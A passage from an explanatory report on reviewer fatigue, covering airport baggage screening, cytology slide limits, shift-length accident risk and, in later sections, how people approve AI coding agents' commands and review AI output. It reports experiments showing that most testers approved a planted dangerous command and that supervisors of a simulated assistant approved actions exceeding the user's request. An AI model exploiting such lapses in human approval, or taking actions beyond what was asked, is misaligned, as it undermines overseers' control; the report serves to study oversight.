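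That is enough for a first impression, but Buser recommends at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reliability rises with the number of threats according to a standard formula. If the current number gives a reliability of r, then k times as many give

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.7 times as many threats, or about 170 per screener.

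The system is a poor way to tell whether one screener is tiring on a particular afternoon, because each session includes too few fictional threats. The airport put them on 2.9% of bags, so a screener checking five or six bags a minute sees about three in a 20-minute session. Even with 100 threats and a true catch rate of 85%, the measured rate can easily be seven points too high or too low by chance. Researchers have to pool many sessions to find a decline within sessions.

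The measure also became less reliable over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 fictional threats per screener in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth. Average catch rates had risen, probably leaving less room for screeners to differ. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year, so that screeners don't learn to recognise them.

Buser compared screeners' scores on fictional threats with the results of 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores also caught more of the real items. Overall, screeners caught 79.5% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional threats. Other researchers had found that about a third of fictional images looked unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes spot the editing instead of the weapon.

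### Tests of the 20-minute rule

The 20-minute figure doesn't seem to come from research on baggage screening. Buser, citing an airport security expert, says it probably came from laboratory studies of the vigilance decrement. But a bag, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the screener decides or a time limit runs out, and the screener has to give an answer for every bag.

Few studies had been done outside the laboratory, even on the tasks that inspired the rule. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four that had tested it in real work. One early study of radar operators found a decline at 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and at 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 operators. The other two covered breast screening and baggage screening.

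In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed four months of fictional-threat results from baggage screeners at an Australian airport. Sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. When screeners viewed fewer than 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate did not fall. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that at faster viewing rates, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 minutes.

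The 2020 paper describes a smaller decline, of about two percentage points, beginning after ten minutes. That fits the 20-minute figure but not the 30-minute one. If the catch rate did fall to 87%, screeners were missing 13% of fictional threats after half an hour, more than twice the share they missed at the start.

This is the best evidence for a limit near 20 minutes, at least on busy lanes. But the Australian data did not include false alarms, so screeners may only have become stricter about what they flagged. Sessions that ended early also provided no data for the later minutes. If supervisors let sessions run long when short of staff, the late results came from the most hectic periods.

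The 2020 laboratory experiment tested the rule. One group of screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of viewing, while the other viewed images for an hour without a break. Each image appeared for at most 12 seconds, and the order of image sets varied so that later bags were no harder on average. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then stayed level. Breaks made no significant difference to the catch rate, the false alarm rate or sensitivity, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

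Buser and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect a two-point fall in the catch rate. When threats were rare, each screener's result for a 20-minute period was based on only about a dozen threats. The screeners also knew that mistakes would have no consequences, and each took the hour-long test only twice, several weeks apart.

In the later field study, Buser and colleagues extended sessions at a working checkpoint for four months. They asked 22 screeners to view images for up to 60 minutes at a time, stopping earlier if they felt tired, while another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a separate room, away from the noise of the lanes. The first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes. Overall catch rates were almost identical, at 85.5% for the first group and 85.7% for the second.

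In the longer sessions, the change in catch rate over time depended on the number of images viewed per minute. The table gives estimates calculated from the study's published odds ratios. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "low" and "high" are one standard deviation below and above the average load.

| Images per minute | Catch rate early in session | Catch rate late in session |
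|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The two-point fall at average load was not statistically significant, but the difference between high and low loads was. At high load, screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. They seem to have required stronger evidence before sending a bag, perhaps to save effort. Buser and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not know how many of the rejected bags were harmless.

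In both the field study and the Australian one, long sessions did the most harm when the pace was high, but the studies differed on what counted as a high pace. Screeners in the field study viewed about seven images a minute across all the long sessions, already well above the Australian cutoff of 5.4. The quiet room may have helped them, or their bags and equipment may have been easier to work with.

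Screeners also partly set their own pace. A screener who only glances at each bag gets through more images per minute and will probably miss more threats, even if the queue is no longer than usual. So it is unclear how much of the decline a slower conveyor belt would prevent. Screeners could also stop when tired, which may have made long sessions look safer than compulsory long sessions would be.

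Buser and colleagues recommend considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. On average, screeners in the group with longer sessions said that about 32 minutes was ideal and that viewing became difficult after about 39. The evidence supports trying sessions of this length in remote viewing rooms if screeners can stop early. It is too limited to justify the same change on noisy, busy lanes, where the only field data suggest a decline.

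Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as time on task, load, time of day and the date combined. An airport would probably prevent more misses by helping its weakest screeners improve than by adjusting the 20-minute limit.

### Night shifts under the 20-minute rule

Screeners also work at hours when the body's daily rhythm should make them less alert. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues compared night, early-morning and standard morning shifts at a European airport, using nearly four million bags and 82,251 fictional threats. As in the Swedish nurse study, they compared people working at the same hour who had started at different times.

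Screeners caught 95% of fictional threats, and this rate did not vary detectably between shifts or with the daily rhythm. They wrongly flagged 14% of bags on average, and this rate was 0.3 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early-morning shifts. Only the time they took per bag followed the expected rhythm, as they worked more slowly soon after waking and during the dip after midday.

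These results are more reassuring than those of the experiment in which radiologists read bone X-rays less accurately after a nine-hour night shift. Screeners typically viewed images for only about 20 minutes before changing jobs, which may have protected them. The fictional threats were also easy to see. Screeners caught 95% of them, so the results may not show whether fatigue makes people miss the hardest ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that night work poses no security risk, but their data support that conclusion only for threats as easy to see as these.

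### Slides that a machine has partly read

The American slide limit was set when readers examined every slide in full. ASCT pointed out in 2012 that the limit predates automated screening and much of the data entry that readers now do, and asked for flexibility to accommodate new technology. In modern systems, a machine scans the slide and selects small areas, called fields, for the reader to view. The reader can call the slide negative if those fields look normal, but must examine the whole slide if any cell looks abnormal.

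Regulators had to decide how much such a slide counts toward the daily limit. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports the method federal agencies and the College of American Pathologists agreed on.

| How the reader examines the slide | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Whole slide, without machine selection | 1 slide |
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 slides |
| Machine-selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

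If a share f of machine-read slides needs full examination, the reader's daily maximum is

100 / (0.5 + f)

This rule allows 200 slides a day, or 2.4 minutes each, when every slide looks normal in the selected fields. It allows about 143, or 3.4 minutes each, when a fifth of them need full examination. Federal guidance permits a limit above 100 only if the device's official instructions state one, and nobody may examine more than 100 whole slides a day.

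This arithmetic helps explain why professional bodies recommended lower limits for machine-assisted reading. Under the half-slide count, a partial view counts as half the work, but the reader still makes a complete decision about each patient and can make twice as many in a day. If the reader misjudges the selected fields, nobody looks at the rest of the slide.

The counting method also discourages readers from ordering a full examination, which raises the amount a slide counts towards the limit from 0.5 to 1.5 and takes several more minutes. A reader who is behind schedule therefore has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is normal. People who check AI output face the same temptation when they can approve an item with a click but have to open the full record to question it. A workload limit that counts items cannot remove this temptation, and one that counts a quick approval as less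 than a full review may even strengthen it.

States can set lower limits. In August 2026, the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, published proposed revisions to its standards that include a maximum of 80 cervical slides in no less than eight hours, or 100 slides when the total includes other kinds. Reading 80 slides in eight hours allows six minutes for each, compared with 4.8 minutes under the federal limit.

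The federal rule does not tie its 100-slide limit to any measured drop in detection. According to official guidance, not everyone can accurately examine that many. Readers' personal limits are better supported because supervisors must base them on each reader's results, but their reliability depends on how well the laboratory finds missed cases.

### How much the 10% recheck can find

Laboratories look for missed cases mainly by rescreening. Under the same federal rule, a qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases that readers called negative. The laboratory must choose the cases at random and recheck every slide in them. The rechecked slides count towards the second person's slide limit, so a laboratory cannot meet the requirement by overloading its supervisors.

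Suppose a reader examines 100 slides a day, five of them abnormal, and catches four but marks the fifth as negative. The recheck has a 10% chance of including that slide. If the second person also catches 80% of abnormal slides, the recheck would find only 8% of the reader's misses.

The recheck works better for measuring performance. Over six months, or about 125 working days, it would find around 10 of this reader's 125 missed slides. For a reader who missed twice as many, it would find about 20. That difference is large enough to prompt a closer look, though chance could account for some of it.

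A decline within the day would be much harder to detect. Suppose the reader catches 85% of abnormal slides in the first half of the day and 75% in the second. After six months, the recheck would have found about four misses from the first halves and six from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the decline, the laboratory would have to combine many readers' results and record when they examined each slide. Rechecking negatives also doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

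### What a legal maximum can guarantee

A legal maximum rules out extreme schedules. A laboratory cannot lawfully ask someone to read 300 conventional slides in a day, and a European airport cannot normally keep a screener at a busy monitor for three hours. These limits apply whether or not a manager notices that somebody is tired, and even when the employer is under the most pressure to work faster.

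Complying with either limit does not ensure careful review. A screener can follow the 20-minute rule and still rush every bag, and the field study suggests that time on task does little harm unless the pace is high. A slide reader can stay under 100 slides and still spend only 30 seconds on some of them. The European rule also sets the same limit for the best and worst screeners, despite the large differences between them. The American law is better designed because it restricts the average pace and requires supervisors to adjust the limit to each person, but its limit of 100 slides has no clearer basis than the European limit of 20 minutes.

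Enforcing the limit depends on records of slides and hours. During inspections in 2024, federal officials found laboratories that had no proper procedure for reducing the limit on short days, and one of them also had no procedure for recording total slides and hours. Without the hours, a laboratory cannot tell whether 60 slides was lawful, because a person who read for five hours could examine 62 but a person who read for four could examine only 50.

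## Approving the actions of an AI coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also acts on the developer's computer, such as by changing files, running tests or downloading other people's code. Like a baggage screener, a developer who supervises an agent sees many harmless items and, rarely, a dangerous one. Unlike the screener, the developer is usually trying to do other work at the same time and can often turn off the approval requests.

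### How an agent asks permission

When an action needs approval, the agent stops and displays it, often as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The developer approves it, refuses it, or approves it and tells the agent not to ask about similar commands again. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. It can read and search files without asking.

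The approval prompt often gives the developer little information to judge by. Most commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a fully alert developer who reads that whole prompt can't tell whether the command is safe.

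Some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so fewer people now approve each action by hand.

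### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It accepts that most of the commands were probably safe, but thinks that a rate this high suggests many users click without reading. The approval rate can't settle the question, because it hardly depends on how many dangerous requests people catch:

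approval rate = 1 − prevalence × catch rate − (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the job done another way. They would approve 96.9% of all requests if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they caught none.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% means the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users could have become more used to approving commands, or newer models could be proposing fewer bad ones. A change in who still approved by hand is a less likely explanation, because when impatient users turn off their prompts and others write rules for routine commands, users should refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts.

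Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests, and takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may, since a plan contains more information than a one-line command. But a plan also has many steps, and one bad step is reason enough to reject it. If users object to 3% of individual steps, they will reject a plan with n steps with a probability of

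1 − 0.97ⁿ

which reaches 39% at 16 steps, with no extra care at all.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer can spot a misunderstanding much more easily in a plan than in a single command.

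### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study, away from their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

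Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Having the testers review commands after the check would have stopped only six more dangerous ones.

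A tester who approved a blatantly dangerous command probably either hadn't read it or hadn't understood it. Anthropic calls the participants "paid professional testers", while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes a chart caption that calls them paid developers. Their background matters because someone who can't interpret shell commands will miss a dangerous one whatever the time of day.

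Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's real users do, their sensitivity to the difference between dangerous and ordinary commands was z(13.6%) − z(3%), or about 0.78, which is very poor. Their sensitivity was zero if they refused ordinary commands as often as dangerous ones.

The setting also makes 13.6% an unreliable estimate for real work. Testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have approved actions more freely than they would in real work, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product, which is another reason to want more detail about the method.

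### Whether repetition caused the decline

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, although Anthropic describes the difference as people doing worse as sessions got longer.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group, but the late group can't have had many more than 300 testers, or the overall rate would have been lower than 13.6%. If it had 300, chance could not explain a gap this large. If it had only 40, a rate of 5% would mean two refusals, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 17%, and the evidence for a decline would be weak.

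Selection is a more serious problem here, as it was in the first section, where reviewers differed in speed. Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous command at random. If the command appeared after a certain time, or halfway through the session, testers who clicked quickly would be more likely to have passed 50 prompts by then. Suppose careful testers refuse 50% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 3%, wherever the command appears. If careful testers make up 30% of the early group and 4% of the late group, the early group catches 17% of dangerous commands and the late group 5%, even though no tester got worse.

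If the share of careful testers fell by only half, from 30% to 15%, the late catch rate would be about 10%. Selection could explain a large part of the decline, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

A change in the commands is a less likely cause. The automated check blocked about the same share at every stage of the session, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise, at least for software.

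Even if the earlier prompts did cause the decline, the testers need not have been tired. As in the laboratory watches, they may have learned how rare the signals were and read less closely. Someone who begins with no idea how common dangerous requests are, and then sees n harmless ones in a row, can estimate the chance that the next is dangerous as

1 / (n + 2)

This gives 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50, but a rare unsafe request can still delete a database. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people using AI also checked less after repeated success, when little was at stake or time was short. After a rest, a tired reviewer might pay more attention but would still remember that the last 50 requests were safe.

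The experiment doesn't show how long a decline takes either, because Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. At that pace, 50 prompts take about eight minutes, but in a slower session they could take hours. The result therefore offers no evidence about the time of day and very little about time on task.

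The early group's low refusal rate matters more than the decline. If all the testers had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, but they would still have approved 83% of all the dangerous commands.

### Misses within the first few minutes

In other experiments too, people approved many bad requests before they had time to tire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people each approved or refused 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

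The group approved those seven 40% of the time. Its members spent less than two and a half minutes on all their decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people allowed a phone call to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Leaving out the call, the group approved the other six 32% of the time.

Researchers suggested alert fatigue as the explanation for the Montreal colonoscopy results. If it also affects people approving an agent's actions, they should decide more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Another of Yan's groups saw only ten prompts because an automated reviewer had already allowed eight routine actions. This group approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts, though the difference could easily be chance. Fewer prompts did not noticeably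 help, but 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

Giving people more information had a clearer effect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people for each kind.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | Median time |
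|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Details, restrictions and log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the action's effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

The people who saw a full log refused more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones, but the d' values, calculated from the published rates, suggest that they were better at telling the two apart. It is uncertain whether reorganising the same facts helped, because the interval for that comparison includes no effect. Far fewer than half of real requests are unsafe, so developers would probably catch fewer of the unsafe ones than these volunteers did.

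But better prompts add to the workload. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At the median times in the table, 100 requests would take 27 minutes to review with a short description and 64 minutes with a full log. A developer who allows only half an hour for 100 full logs would have to skip some of the information, even when well rested.

Some evidence about hurry comes from a browser game in which players approved or blocked an AI agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, grouping the plays by the number of commands completed. This avoids mixing fast and slow players, which may have been a problem in Anthropic's comparison. In every group, players improved over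 the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end.

The late decline appeared in plays with few commands as well as many, so it seems to depend more on the time left than on the number of decisions made. The creator suggests that players may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before the clock ran out. If so, they were more like the food inspectors who shortened their last visit of the day than like tired reviewers.

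### The strain of supervising AI

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of the 107 developers who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 48% said they read requests carefully. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. If they do, a developer may click through harmless requests all day and still stop at a dangerous one. The testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly did not stop, though they may have been less familiar with such commands or had less to lose.

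Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action, such as running risky commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

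Supervising agents can be tiring even when they save work overall. In the same survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The hardest were reviewing code they had not written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right.

The most widely reported evidence of such strain comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 workers at large American companies. They asked whether the workers had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14%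 said yes. The share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

Checking AI output seemed to be a particular burden. Workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Fortune, 2026). Workers with "brain fry" reported 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors than those without it (Allwork.Space, *Heavy AI use is causing brain fry among workers, study finds*, 2026). Minor errors were easy to correct, while major ones affected safety, outcomes or important decisions (Help Net Security, *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*).

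All of these figures are self-reported. Respondents also had to judge what caused their fatigue, and a single episode was enough to answer yes. Exhausted people may remember more of their mistakes, and a demanding job could cause both the exhaustion and the errors. The errors were mistakes at work in general, so they don't show how often reviewers catch faulty AI output.

The survey is better evidence that supervising AI can be tiring than that tired supervisors miss more errors. It also suggests that workload is a cause of this fatigue, since workers who believed their company expected more output because of AI reported more of it. Workers whose managers made time for questions about AI reported less fatigue.

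### Reviews of AI-written code and clinical notes

Code review takes place over a longer period than command approval. Before a team adds a proposed change to a shared program, someone reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Together they completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

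On average, these reviewers approved 30.5% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. About half became more approving and 28% became less approving. Yu and colleagues expected the reviewers' written comments to become vaguer or more repetitive, but found no such decline on four measures of how informative the comments were. Reviewers who had stopped reading would probably have written less specific comments, and this group still approved only about a third of changes in the second half.

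The rise does not seem to be due to reviewers becoming more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written code showed no similar trend. Improvements in the agents' code may explain the rise. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience still predicted approval after they adjusted for the calendar date, which counts against that explanation. However, experience and date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Developers may also have learned to give the agents more suitable tasks.

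Yu and colleagues had no records of defects in the approved code, which would have helped show whether the reviewers had become careless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing for this with planted errors. The GitHub data also compare earlier and later months, so they can't show whether reviewers get worse between morning and evening.

*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small medical study, compares morning and afternoon visits to an orthopaedic office where doctors corrected notes drafted by AI. Across 68 visits, they spent an average of 66 seconds editing a draft in the morning and 45 seconds in the afternoon. Based on the published standard deviations, this 21-second difference has a margin of error of about 13 seconds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the visits were independent.

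The time doctors spent writing notes themselves fell much less, from 85 seconds to 78. Simpler afternoon visits should have shortened both tasks, so they probably don't explain the whole drop in editing time. The doctors may have checked the drafts less carefully in the afternoon, received better drafts, or become quicker at correcting them. The study timed the doctors but didn't count the mistakes they left in.

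Research on AI-drafted replies to patients often has the same limitation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. These studies commonly measured how much clinicians changed the drafts and how long the messages were. In trials at working clinics, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used, but the number of edits doesn't show whether they caught the errors, because a clinician can rewrite the greeting and still miss a wrong dose.

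## Scheduling human review of AI output

Most organisations set shifts and breaks before measuring how their own reviewers perform through the day, so they have to rely on evidence from other kinds of work. Research on very long shifts and night work has focused far more on injuries and accidents than on the quality of decisions.

### Accident risk by shift length and hour

*Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries* (Folkard and Lombardi, 2006) pooled studies from mines, factories and transport. It included only studies in which the danger was about the same on every shift or the researchers had corrected for differences. A later update of its estimates combined 29 studies. The table gives the change in the risk of injury or accident, with 95% intervals for the update.

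| Comparison | 2006 estimate | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon shift against morning shift | +15% | +12% (−24% to +64%) |
| Night shift against morning shift | +28% | +36% (+15% to +60%) |
| Fourth night in a row against the first | +36% | +36% (+14% to +62%) |
| Fourth morning or day shift in a row against the first | +17% | +9% (−10% to +32%) |
| Long shift against a normal one | +13% at 10 hours, +27.5% at 12 hours | +34% above 12 hours (+4% to +51%) |
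| End of a two-hour stretch against the first half hour after a break | about +100% | +62% (0% to +162%) |

The figures for long shifts are averages over the whole shift, so they understate the risk in the last hours. If the average risk is 1 over the first eight hours and 1.275 over all twelve, then

average risk in hours 9 to 12 = (12 × 1.275 − 8 × 1) / 4 ≈ 1.8

The same method gives a risk of about 1.65 for hours 9 and 10 and 2 for hours 11 and 12. This probably explains why another review, *Shift and night work and long working hours*, reported that the risk at around 12 hours was twice the risk at eight.

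Accident risk changes little within an ordinary workday. It is slightly higher from the second to the fifth hour, and Folkard and Lombardi estimate that any shift length from four to nine hours is about equally safe. How people divide their weekly hours matters more. In their model, a 48-hour week carries 3% more risk than a standard 40-hour week if it is worked as six eight-hour days, and 25% more if it is worked as four 12-hour days.

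Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021) found a smaller effect in a stricter review, *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*. They criticised earlier reviews for relying on largely the same studies, some of them never peer-reviewed. Using only the studies with a moderate risk of bias, they found 24% more incidents among people who worked more than 12 hours a day (interval 11% to 40%), but no increase among those who worked more than eight (−7%, interval −28% to 19%). They rated the certainty of both results as low, and none of the 22 studies they accepted was a randomised trial.

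Accident research supports limiting shifts to 12 hours and, less strongly, to eight. It gives no reason to cut an eight-hour review shift to six.

### Why reviewers may not follow the accident figures

Missed faults may not rise with shift length as much as injuries do. Workers get hurt partly because their muscles tire and because they are near machinery, neither of which affects someone reading a draft. A lapse of a second or two can also cause an accident, whereas a reviewer who briefly loses concentration can reread the paragraph. If missed faults did rise in proportion to injuries, a reviewer who misses 20% of faults on an eight-hour shift would miss about 26% on a 12-hour one.

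Studies of work between breaks suggest that risk and catch rate don't change together. The doubling of risk over two hours was found at a single engineering plant, where workers had a break after every two hours. English mammogram readers also worked without a break, sometimes for two hours or more, and their catch rate did not change significantly.

The accident figures could also understate the problem, because workers have a strong personal reason to avoid injury, while a reviewer who approves a faulty output may never hear about it.

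Differences in reporting can distort accident records as well as error counts. Folkard and Lombardi describe an engineering company that recorded far fewer injuries at night. By day, injured workers went to a nurse at the company clinic. At night the clinic was closed and security guards gave first aid at the gatehouse, so workers probably didn't report minor injuries. Similarly, an organisation that counts only the review errors someone later notices could undercount those made at night if fewer people look at the night's output.

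### Nights, breaks and the order of cases

Besides the accident data, there is some evidence that night work reduces accuracy. Radiologists were less accurate at reading bone X-rays after a night shift than after an equally long day shift, although airport screeners caught as many easily seen threats at night as by day. If a mistake would be serious and the output can wait, it is better to review it in the morning.

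Holding overnight outputs for review in the morning creates a backlog. If an AI system produces 400 outputs evenly over 24 hours, about 133 arrive during the eight hours of the night. At six minutes each, they need about 13 hours of review, which would occupy a team of three until early afternoon. Without extra reviewers in the morning, the team would avoid the risk of reviewing while tired but might make mistakes by rushing.

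The direct evidence that breaks improve accuracy is weak. They made no clear difference to airport screeners' accuracy or Swedish nurses' ratings. Breaks are still worth having for the reviewers' sake, and they probably matter more where the work can't be paused. But ten minutes of breaks in every hour removes a sixth of the review time, so each item gets less attention unless the manager also adds staff or reduces the queue.

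A fixed limit on consecutive items has even less support, because a limit that suits mammograms may be too high for breast MRI scans. Letting reviewers stop when they feel tired avoids guessing at a limit.

Rotating people between tasks is common advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, recommends it in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) as a way to prevent habituation. Airport screeners already rotate, but the studies of them compared shifts or session lengths, and none separated the effect of changing tasks from the effect of the rest it gave.

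Reserving mornings for hard cases does not by itself reduce the number of items that people check when tired. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults in the first half of a shift and 75% in the second, with ten faults in each half. The reviewer will catch 15.5 of the 20 faults on average, whichever ten come first. If five serious faults from the second half swap places with five minor ones from the first, the expected total stays the same, but the reviewer catches on average one more serious fault every four shifts.

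Reviewing risky items early brings a small gain at almost no expense, provided that someone can tell in advance which items are risky. The start of each reviewer's shift is a better time for them than the morning, since someone who starts work at 2 p.m. is fresh then. Reviewers should also be free to leave an unfinished item for the next day, because restaurant inspectors seemed to cut visits short when they might otherwise get home late.

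### When there is too little review time

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Review then needs 40 hours a day. Three reviewers with six usable hours each have 18 hours, or 2.7 minutes per output. The number of reviewers needed is

reviewers = outputs per day × minutes per output / (60 × usable hours per reviewer)

which gives 400 × 6 / (60 × 6), or 6.7, so the team needs seven people.

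A better timetable can't make up the difference, because it only moves the same 18 hours around. If the three reviewers spent the full six minutes on every output, they would finish 180 a day and leave 220. After a five-day week the backlog would be 1,100 outputs, more than six days of work for the whole team. Overtime would not solve the problem either, since each reviewer would need over 13 usable hours a day. In practice, somebody will start approving outputs without a full check.

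Public bodies have made this mistake, and their checks could fail even when staff were not tired. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

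Generative AI can create such a shortage quickly. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, write that an employee can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while an expert needs hours to check and rewrite it. They estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed these shares. They base this estimate on a panel discussion with people from industry, not on measurements. Reviewers who could not keep up sometimes had to "let it go".

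### What happens to accuracy

In a small experiment, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at a faster one. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. If we treat the cases as independent, the increase of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Four of the five radiologists did worse when they hurried. The experiment is more direct evidence than the higher error rates on neuroradiologists' busiest shifts, which could partly reflect different patients.

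Reviewers can sometimes spend less time per item without checking less. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested reports that began as drafts from the language model GPT-4, with one to three errors planted in half of the cases. The average reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435, with no significant difference in clinically important errors. A draft saves the radiologist some writing, so the time spent looking at the scan need not fall. But the study was a pilot and may have been too small to detect a moderate rise in errors.

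The reviewers in the staffing example would have 55% less time per output, compared with 24% less in the pilot. If they spend most of the six minutes checking, they would have to check less. How many more faults they would miss depends on the task, and a manager can't estimate that from either study.

### Ways to close the gap

To compare the options, assume that 20 of the 400 outputs are faulty, and that reviewers catch 80% of faults when they spend about six minutes on each output and 60% when they spend less than three.

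| Arrangement | Outputs people check | Minutes for each | Faulty share of those outputs | Faults caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers check everything | 400 | 2.7 | 5.0% | 12 |
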